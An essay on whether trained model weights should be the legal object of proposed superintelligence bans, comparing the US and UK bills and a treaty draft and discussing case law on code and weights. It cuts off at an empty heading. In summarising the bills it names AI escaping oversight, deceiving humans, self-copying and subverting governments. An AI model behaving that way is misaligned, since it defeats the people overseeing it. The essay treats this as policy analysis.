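# Trained model weights as the legal object of a superintelligence ban

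## Model weights and the superintelligence bans now proposed

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids people to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed several, including bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Each needs a legal object, the thing that the law forbids people to make, hold or use. One option under discussion is the trained weights of an AI model, the file of numbers that training produces and from which every copy of the model runs. None of the four proposals covered here adopts this option. They target AI systems or what those systems can do, and cover weights only in side provisions.

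### What weights are

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. At each step the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For a single unit of the network, the calculation is

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and f is a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative value into zero. The constant b is a "bias", which engineers usually count among the weights. A large model has up to trillions of them. Engineers also call them parameters.

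Nobody picks these values by hand. Training begins with random ones and corrects them in small steps. To train a language model, a program takes a passage of text, runs the network on the opening words and reads off the probability that the network gives to each possible next word. It then works out a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the true next word got a low probability. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves the weight that way:

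new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small step size that the developers choose. After the program has done this over trillions of words, the network predicts text well. In post-training, developers then adjust the same weights further, using example answers, human ratings or tasks with checkable results.

Training a model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of AI chips, together with software that fixes the order of the multiplications (the architecture). The chips compute a probability for each possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Running the model doesn't change the weights, so the file is identical after a million conversations. Anyone with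 an exact copy of the file, the architecture and enough chips has the same model.

An AI model is the weights plus the architecture. People use AI systems, which combine a model with instructions, tools, memory, safeguards, computing time and sometimes other models. The same weights can power both a chatbot that answers questions about lost parcels and an agent that writes and runs its own code. A law that applies to systems could ban the agent and allow the chatbot, but a law that applies to weights would have to treat them alike.

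### Four decisions inside a ban

The drafter of a superintelligence ban has to decide four things: what object the law names, how an inspector or court recognises it, which acts the law forbids, and what the authorities seize after a breach. In drug law, all four concern the same substance. The statute names heroin, a laboratory identifies it by its chemistry, it is a crime to make, possess or sell it, and the police confiscate it.

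An AI law can have a different object, legal test, prohibited act and remedy. For example, a legislature could name superintelligent systems as the object, use the amount of training computation as the test, forbid the training run and have the courts seize the weights. Such a law would allow weights to be seized without banning weights in general.

### Where the proposals stand

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it. The statement sets out no legal mechanism, but a draft bill that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026)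 prepared in March quoted it in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar draft treaty, and the treaty definitions quoted below come from that version. Both are private drafts and are not legally binding.

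Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it has become law by then. According to a critical opinion piece, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar is already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to AI that designs better AI.

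ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, wrote Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. Private members' bills like this one rarely pass because they get too little parliamentary time, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but remained open to narrower measures on national security risks.

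More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to reconsider. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, the Commons' first chance to debate it in principle. The date seems to have passed without a debate, because on 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, was still announcing the first one, to be led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP.

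Stan quotes the bill's aim as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The same wording opens ControlAI's campaign draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The clauses discussed below come from that draft, and the bill before Parliament may differ in detail.

### Better than people, or able to overpower them

Superintelligence has two meanings in these texts. One is based on comparison with people, as in the Statement's preamble, which describes AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The other is based on power, specifically whether the AI could defeat those who would try to stop it.

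ControlAI's UK draft defines an ASI system by its power, without reference to human intelligence. Under section 3, it is an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate amendment that Sobel has backed, similarly describes superintelligence as AI systems that can compromise national security autonomously, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The treaty on the book's website combines power with superhuman intelligence, so that an AI counts as ASI if its "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

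The American sponsors treat either of the two as enough, but their wording for the comparison with people has changed. Their 3 September announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors had not yet released the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the bar at capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" them.

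Press accounts from the week of the bill's introduction describe a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the banned system as one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti describes it as exceeding human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) as exceeding human cognition across domains. None of the three includes systems that only match human performance, as the early summary did. An AI that did a wide range of office work exactly as well as a competent person would therefore be superintelligent under the early summary but lawful under the comparison the reporters describe. The test of power changed less. It still covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the press accounts add humanity's destruction.

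The proposed bans use different ideas, but all of them apply to AI systems. The UK draft's definition of an AI system covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition does not mention neural networks or weights, so it would also apply to future AI built on other principles.

### Catching it before it exists

If a ban defines superintelligence by capability, such as the ability to overpower a government, nobody can confirm that a system meets the definition until it exists. By then, a law against building it has failed. All the drafters who wrote operative rules therefore rely on earlier signs.

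The American bill targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason counts six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The bill would make any system that displays one of these characteristics unlawful. It would also temporarily pause advanced AI, using training compute to decide what the pause covers.

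Reason, a magazine hostile to the bill, complains that the bill's list of traits already covers today's products. It bases this on the sponsors' own press release, which stated that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is consistent with Reason's complaint because simpler systems may show none of the listed traits. But if the sponsors' description of current models is right, the leading laboratories would be in breach on the day the ban took effect, long before anyone had built a superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

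ControlAI divides its warning signs into resources, skills and accelerants. Ministers must specify computing power as a resource. The skills are cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. The accelerant is automated AI research, and intentionally pursuing it is itself an offence. Section 8 of the draft also shifts part of the burden of proof by presuming a substantial risk of developing ASI if a developer's work has materially improved one of the listed skills. A prosecutor must still show that the developer failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

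The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website goes furthest. Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from its international agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors have to establish only that the work went over the limits without permission, so they need not measure how intelligent the result is or find out what the developers intended. This rule is much easier to enforce than a test of capability, but it puts a laboratory training a harmless model above the limits in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence.

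### What the bans forbid, and where weights appear

The UK draft makes it an offence to develop an ASI system or facilitate its development, whether intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, and to intentionally deploy or operate one. Individuals face up to life imprisonment, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft does not list possession as an offence, so on a plain reading, someone who stored a superintelligent model's weights but had neither trained nor run the model would commit no offence, unless a court regarded storing them as facilitating further development.

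The American bill does cover possession. According to Reason, it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. But the bill again applies to a system, and a weight file on a disk has no tools, instructions or chips to run on, and displays no traits until someone loads it. It is therefore unclear whether someone who holds only the file possesses a system that displays a dangerous trait. A prosecutor would argue that the file needs only ordinary equipment to display the trait, and a defendant would argue that this equipment is what makes it a system. A drafter who wanted to ban possession of the idle file would do better to name weights explicitly.

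The UK draft mentions weights only at sentencing, when the court must order their forfeiture along with other products of the offence. Before sentencing, it covers working systems. Under section 25, an inspector can demand access to an AI system "including its interfaces, tools and technical functionality", and can operate and test it. Under the American proposal, as its sponsors summarise it, a new federal department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, but the summary does not specify what would have to be destroyed. This would surely include the weights, because the model could be restored from a surviving copy.

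Weights do appear in American draft legislation outside the bans. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, which summarises a draft law on the oversight of frontier models, lists "model weight" as a defined term, separate from "artificial intelligence models" and "frontier model".

Weights have a less visible but more important role in the treaty. The treaty defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, whether in the first large run or in later fine-tuning. It also has a category for the methods used to create frontier models, which includes better ways of adjusting the weights but excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

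## How a ban defined on weights would work, and the case for one

None of these drafts bans weights themselves, so the clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

A law could define weights as the numbers that training has set inside a neural network, in any format and on any medium, whether or not training has finished. It would ban a set of weights if the training that produced it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP across all stages, if the model that uses it can reach a level of performance set in a schedule to the law, or if the minister has listed it by name. Creating, possessing, copying, transferring or running banned weights would be an offence, where running weights means making a computer under one's control calculate with them. Creating weights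 that exceed the FLOP limit would be an offence whatever the person knew. In every other case, the person would be guilty only if they knew the facts that bring the weights under the ban, or ignored an obvious risk that those facts were true. The inspectorate, and anyone acting on its written orders, could hold banned weights to test them, keep them as evidence or destroy them. A person who discovers that they hold banned weights would commit no offence by holding them if they report it within 24 hours and neither copy nor run them.

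### How the parts fit together

The definition in 1(1) covers a saved file and the values in the chips' memory during training, but deliberately leaves out the architecture. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and defined a model as the parameters plus the architecture. If the clause banned models in this sense, a smuggler could leave behind the architecture, a comparatively short program, and carry the weights legally.

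Weights are covered if they meet any one of the three tests in 1(2). A developer can apply the compute test in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. The figure of 10²⁶ is a placeholder. The capability test is closer to the purpose of a superintelligence ban, but testers can apply it only once the weights exist, and the result depends on the tools and computing time they give the model. Listing by name gives the most certainty to everyone who has to obey the law, but the minister has to know about a model before listing it.

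In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models by name, through export controls and not a ban. On 12 June, three days after the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter imposing a licence requirement on both models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all users because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

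The order was quick and clear about which products it covered, but much less clear about why those products were chosen. In a letter to the department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the capability of concern was unique to this developer or also present in unrestricted models, including open-weight models that anyone can download. A court reviewing a ban on named models would probably ask the same questions. A power to list models by name therefore needs published criteria, which would likely be versions of the compute and capability tests.

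Section 2(3) treats the developer more strictly than other people. A company that trains a large model has bought or rented the chips and knows roughly how many operations they will perform, so it is fair to hold it strictly liable, meaning that it can be convicted without proof of knowledge or intent. Someone who merely holds a file, such as a storage company, may have no way to tell whether the Act bans it, because two terabytes of numbers look much the same either way.

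The UK draft is more lenient towards developers on this point because it requires intent or recklessness. However, ControlAI included a rule that breaking the precautions set by ministers is enough to establish recklessness if the breach is connected to the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. Neither the UK draft nor the specimen clause has an exception for research. Under the UK draft, it is no defence that the developer meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code or did the work as an adjunct to other research.

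### One training run, day by day

Suppose a company rents 50,000 AI chips from a cloud host for a sixty-day training run. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, the daily total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the run passes 10²⁶ after about 23.1 days. At the end of each day the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights as they stand, so that the run can resume after a fault. Checkpoint 23 has taken 9.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is legal. About three and a half hours into day 24, the numbers in the chips' memory cross the limit, and the company has committed the offence of creating banned weights. Checkpoint 24, which the software saves at the end of that day, is the first banned file. Prosecutors would build their case on it, because the contents of the memory keep changing and nobody preserves them.

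If the company stopped at checkpoint 23, it would have a legal file that another three and a half hours of training would turn into a banned one. The words "with all stages added together" are there so that anyone who resumes the training starts from the existing count and creates banned weights after those few hours. Selling checkpoint 23 would still be legal unless the drafter set a lower limit for transfers.

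The date is less clear under the capability test. The inspectorate might find that checkpoint 40 reaches the level in Schedule 1, then test the earlier files and find that checkpoint 33 does too but checkpoint 32 does not. The ban would then have covered the weights since day 33, but the company would have been guilty at that point only if it had ignored an obvious risk, for instance because its own test scores were climbing steeply. If the minister instead lists the finished model on day 70, creating it was never an offence, and the company becomes liable by keeping it after that date.

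The UK draft would apply to this company sooner. It prohibits engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system, so the company could commit the offence on the first day of work, before it has any useful weights. But a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose of the work or the company's recklessness, and convince a jury that the system would have met the definition of ASI. Under the specimen's compute test, the prosecutor needs the usage logs for the chips. I expect the specimen would lead to far more convictions, including some of companies whose models were harmless.

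The company commits the offence when it creates the weights. The specimen does not settle which of the company's staff are also guilty, and a real statute could borrow the UK draft's rule on individuals. Under that rule, anyone who is wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in it, also commits it. Employees have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The director who approved a sixty-day schedule would struggle to show this.

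It is harder to say how the ban would apply to the cloud host. The checkpoints are on its disks and its chips do the calculations, so on a literal reading it both possesses and runs the weights. It may be unable to look inside a customer's files, but it knows that it has rented out 50,000 chips for more than three weeks. It can do the same multiplication as the company, so by day 24 it would struggle to deny that it had ignored an obvious risk. The UK draft places a more specific duty on any provider of computing power, which must report to the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that a customer is using that power for an offence under the Act. A provider that fails to report without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty. The largest providers must also keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one receives and, as far as they know, what it is for.

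Suppose a thief breaks into the host's network on day 30, copies checkpoint 24 to a portable drive and sells the drive. Under the specimen, the thief has copied, possessed and transferred banned weights, and a buyer who knows what is on the drive is guilty of possession. Under the UK draft, the thief is probably guilty of a superintelligence offence only if a court decides that the sale facilitated the development of an ASI system. Otherwise prosecutors would have to use computer misuse law, or charge the thief with theft if the courts accept that a file of numbers is property.

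### Making possession a crime

Parliament has recently created a possession offence for a type of AI tool. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images. The official online text lists the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Section 99 of the same Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply tools that create fake intimate images of people, but not to possess them.

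Parliament is willing to punish people for possessing a generator they have never used, but not in every case. One plausible reason for the difference is that possessing child sexual abuse images was already a serious crime. A superintelligence ban could rely on a similar argument, since running the weights would be an offence and running them requires the file.

The precedent is less useful for defining what is banned. Section 72 identifies an image generator by its purpose, as something "made or adapted" for creating these images. Weights for a general-purpose model have no single purpose, and the company that trained them may have intended them for office software. The specimen therefore has to define the banned weights by compute, capability or a list of names, instead of by purpose as the 2026 Act does.

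### Why weights and not products

The first advantage of weights is that training produces them before the product exists. An inspector can find and seize them before anyone has written the product's instructions, connected its tools or signed up a customer. Weights also remain when the product is changed or withdrawn. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but, as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may already have been embedded in the model, and the disclosures did not remove it. A superintelligence ban would fail in the same way if a developer could comply by withdrawing a product and keeping the weights.

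Products that look separate can also share the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two would be one object under a law that defines its object as a model, but two objects that can do different things under a law that defines its object as a system.

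Anthropic measured the difference for the previous version, 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports from the company's table that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI performs by typing commands into a computer. The two had identical weights. Fable scored lower because of its cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An inspector who tested only Fable would therefore underestimate what someone with the weights could do. The UK draft does not explicitly say that its inspectors may have a system's safeguards switched off.

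A product can also use more than one set of weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that when users asked Fable 5 about certain risky topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Fable 5 therefore ran on two sets of weights, and Mythos 5 ran on one of the same two. This makes naming products an unreliable way to ban particular weights.

The Commerce Department's controls named products, which briefly left the version of Anthropic's model with more safeguards under tighter restrictions than the version with fewer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that a list of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. A few days later, *US lifts export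 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls on both, with access returning from 1 July. The distinction made some sense as a decision about which users to trust. A law on weights could make the same decision openly, by listing one set of weights and naming the people allowed to run it.

The early summary of the American bill partly achieves this without mentioning weights, because it also covers systems that are easy to modify to the banned level. Lifting a safeguard is presumably an easy modification for a developer, so if Mythos were banned, Fable would be too. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the two products run on the same weights, and it would be simpler for the law to name the weights.

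Sometimes a ban should target the product rather than the weights. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to it had elicited the behaviour. A ban on the weights would not have addressed that cause. A legislature worried about what customers do with a chatbot might also reasonably permit Fable and restrict Mythos. But the drafters of superintelligence bans are worried about the AI itself and about whoever controls it, and safeguards the developer can remove are little protection against either. For their purpose, I think the weights are the better object, provided the test for banning them is good.

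### Hernández on bans that come too late

Katalina Hernández, who has worked as a corporate lawyer for technology companies, argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (September 2025) that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) must name precursors. AGI is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Campaigners often described the AI they wanted to ban as anything that could lead to human extinction. Hernández objected that a court can confirm an outcome only after it has happened, and that nobody would survive extinction to enforce the law.

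Other areas of law apply before the outcome occurs. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even without a deliberate breach. Under American export law, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent. Hernández's main example was nuclear treaties, which use measurable limits such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

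Weights suit this argument because, like plutonium, they exist before the harm and someone has to be holding them. They are harder to measure, though. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but no instrument can read a model's danger, or the compute spent on it, directly from the file. Hernández suggested thresholds based on capabilities rather than weights, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive people systematically, and offered these only as illustrations. Hernández thought policymakers would fall back on compute limits, a blunt substitute that company lawyers would then find ways around. In the specimen clause, the capability thresholds would go into Schedule 1, and the compute limit is 1(2)(a).

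One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that most of the proposals they had seen already relied on training compute or numbers of chips. Hernández conceded that the original claim was probably too broad, and said it was aimed at the language of campaigners. Bans proposed since then have moved closer to Hernández's position: they list precursors, and they use prison sentences instead of the fines that Hernández expected companies to treat as a business cost.

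Another reader thought Hernández was asking too much of a slogan. Campaigners in the United States called for an "assault weapons" ban, and a federal law later specified the details in 1994. It banned making, transferring or possessing certain guns, identified either by make and model, including copies in any calibre, or by their features. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. Hernández agreed that campaigners need not write like lawyers, but said they should have an answer when a legislator asks exactly what they want to ban.

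The two ways of identifying a gun correspond closely to the tests in the specimen clause. Listing weights by name is like banning guns by make and model, and the compute and capability tests are like banning guns by feature. The gun law also suggests that both approaches have problems.

A third reader argued that the law did little to reduce gun deaths because many of the listed features only made a rifle look military, while some hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful. Compute is more closely related to what a model can do than a rifle's look is to its power, but the criticism would apply if developers found ways to build dangerous models below the compute limit.

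The law exempted magazines made before the ban, and a similar exemption would be a worse mistake with weights. The old magazines remained legal to own and sell, but their number could only fall. If a superintelligence ban exempted weights created before it came into force, the holder of one legal file could make a thousand identical copies, and an inspector could not tell the old file from the new ones. The specimen therefore has no exemption for existing weights.

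The readers also disagreed about whether a ban needs precise limits at all. One of them, Harold, had seen in Tokyo how Japan's tax authority keeps its limits vague and penalises companies that go right up to them. Hernández doubted that this would work across borders, since companies could move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The reader who criticised the gun law wanted the United States and China to publish a list of forbidden methods and treat any new route to superintelligence as forbidden too. Hernández replied that the developers' lawyers would have the job of finding a way around the text. Listing weights by name gives a government some of the flexibility these readers wanted. The minister can add a model nobody foresaw, but only after someone has trained it and the government has found out.

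## What weights are in law: goods, information or speech

Many statutes on theft, import and seizure cover only tangible things, meaning things a person can physically hold. Weights, like plutonium, have to be made and kept somewhere, but that alone does not make them tangible in this sense. Courts have had to decide whether stolen source code is "goods", whether an image generator's weights are an "article", and whether song lyrics are physically present inside a chatbot's model. They have reached different answers, largely because the statutes differ.

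### Concrete but not physical

A trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up two terabytes. Developers can shrink the file to one terabyte or half a terabyte by rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Whatever its size, the file has an exact length and contents, and an engineer with the right access can name the disks that store it and the buildings they are in.

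A lump of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. If a thief takes it, the owner no longer has it, and someone has to carry it across the border to get it to another country. Weights can be sent by cable. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file of weights reaches another country in about 27 minutes. No physical object crosses the border, and the company still has its copy. The drive that holds the weights is a physical good, but the weights themselves are information that could be stored on a different drive.

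### A programmer's last day at Goldman Sachs

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, and in 2009 he accepted a job at a start-up that wanted to build its own. On his last day, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and later flew to Chicago with parts of it on a laptop and a flash drive. The FBI arrested him on his return. A jury convicted him under two federal statutes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

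In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the federal appeals court for New York threw out both convictions of a defendant who had uploaded source code. One of the statutes, the National Stolen Property Act, makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth $5,000 or more across state or national borders. The court held that the uploaded code was none of these. It relied partly on its own 1966 decision about photocopies of secret drug-making procedures. The conviction in that case stood because paper had crossed a state line, but the judges thought the Act would presumably not cover a thief who memorised a formula and wrote it down on the other side. The court also cited another appeals court's ruling on the codes truckers used to collect money transfers, which described the codes as "simply sequences of digits", a description that also fits a weight file.

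The government made two arguments that would also appeal to a prosecutor in a case about stolen weights. First, it argued that Congress had covered electronic theft in 1988 by adding the words "transmit" and "transfer" to the Act, but the court read the change as aimed at electronic transfers of money. Second, it pointed out that Aleynikov had carried the code to Chicago on physical devices, but the court held that the code had to be a good when he stole it, and that storing it on a device later made no difference. A thief who copied checkpoint 24 over the network and then sold it on a portable drive would therefore escape this Act, but one who took the company's own backup drive might not.

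The following year, in *United States v. Agrawal*, the Second Circuit upheld a conviction under the same Act. Samarth Agrawal had printed a bank's trading code on thousands of sheets of paper and taken them home. Nearly all the value in both cases was in the code, but Agrawal's conviction stood because he had taken it on paper.

The other statute in Aleynikov's case, the Economic Espionage Act, does protect trade secrets in electronic form. But at the time it applied only to secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce, and Goldman never meant to sell or license its system. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the result but hoped Congress would reword the Act. In December 2012 Congress extended the Act to products and services used in commerce, but it did not change the word "goods" in the stolen property law.

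Aleynikov's case shows the risk of drafting a ban from existing criminal law. The judges acknowledged that the code was highly valuable but declined to "stretch or update statutory words of plain and ordinary meaning". A court would probably read an American ban on "goods" containing superintelligent weights just as strictly, and would resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour.

### Getty and the meaning of "article"

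In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that a contractor could not keep a customer's database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can possess intangible information at common law. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 lets courts recognise some digital things as property even though nobody can hold them, but leaves the courts to decide which. A file that anyone can copy without limit is unlikely to qualify.

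A judge has nevertheless been willing to treat weights as an "article" under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, so it relied on the Act's rule against importing, possessing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". It argued that the weights, which could be downloaded in Britain, were such an article.

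In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in the High Court that an "article" can be intangible under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The word has little fixed meaning, so she looked at its context in the Act, which counts storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying it. She reasoned that Parliament could hardly have meant to protect authors against a pirated file on a floppy disk but not against the same file in the cloud. Stability argued that nobody can import or possess something intangible. The judge answered that the common-law cases on possession concerned other questions and did not determine the word's meaning in this Act.

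The judgment describes cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation". This is technically wrong, since every file in the cloud is on somebody's disks. The legal reasoning is still sound without that claim, because the customer who controls the file never holds the disks.

Getty still lost, because the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip that held a pirated game for a fraction of a second had qualified. Stable Diffusion's weights did not qualify, because both sides accepted that the weights did not store Getty's pictures. Exposure to those pictures during training had altered the weights, but the result was only the patterns the model had learned.

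The ruling on "article" is somewhat reassuring for drafters of a ban, because it shows that a court can apply concepts such as import and possession to weights when a statute's purpose calls for it. But the judge needed about 25 paragraphs to reach that ruling in a civil case, and a defendant facing prison would contest each of them.

The judge held that someone "makes" weights by producing the record of the information rather than by working the information out, and conceded that this test is harder to apply to weights than to a physical object. A ban on creating weights should therefore specify what counts as a record, as the specimen clause does by covering weights on any medium.

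The position may change on appeal. Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and that the judge who granted it had noted "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had no reason to challenge the ruling on "article", because it had won on that point.

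### Song lyrics inside the numbers

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich found that a model did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA claimed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

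Under the court's test, a judge can conclude that a model memorised a text if a plain prompt brings back the original. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), memorising is a form of reproduction because the work is physically fixed ("körperlich festgelegt") in the model and can be made perceptible indirectly. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and lists the case as pending on appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

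In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the case involved six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), written for a journalists' union, explains that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Such files discard some detail but are still copies.

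The Freelance reads this as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The two courts disagree in tone, but they considered different facts. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights contained any of its pictures, and the judge had no evidence of memorisation, whereas GEMA could show the lyrics in the model's output. A court could follow both decisions by asking, for each work, whether anyone can extract it from the weights.

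"Physically fixed" is a term of copyright law, and it does not show that weights are tangible. A song on a hard disk is physically fixed too, but that does not make the song a physical object. The finding also covers only a few memorised texts in a file that may hold a trillion numbers. A superintelligence ban does not depend on which texts are in the file.

The next important ruling may come from the EU's top court in a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25. The Munich judges referred to the case, and the European Audiovisual Observatory expects it to clarify these questions. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This point concerns the chatbot's responses, so it does little to settle what its weights are in law.

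### Wording that avoids the question

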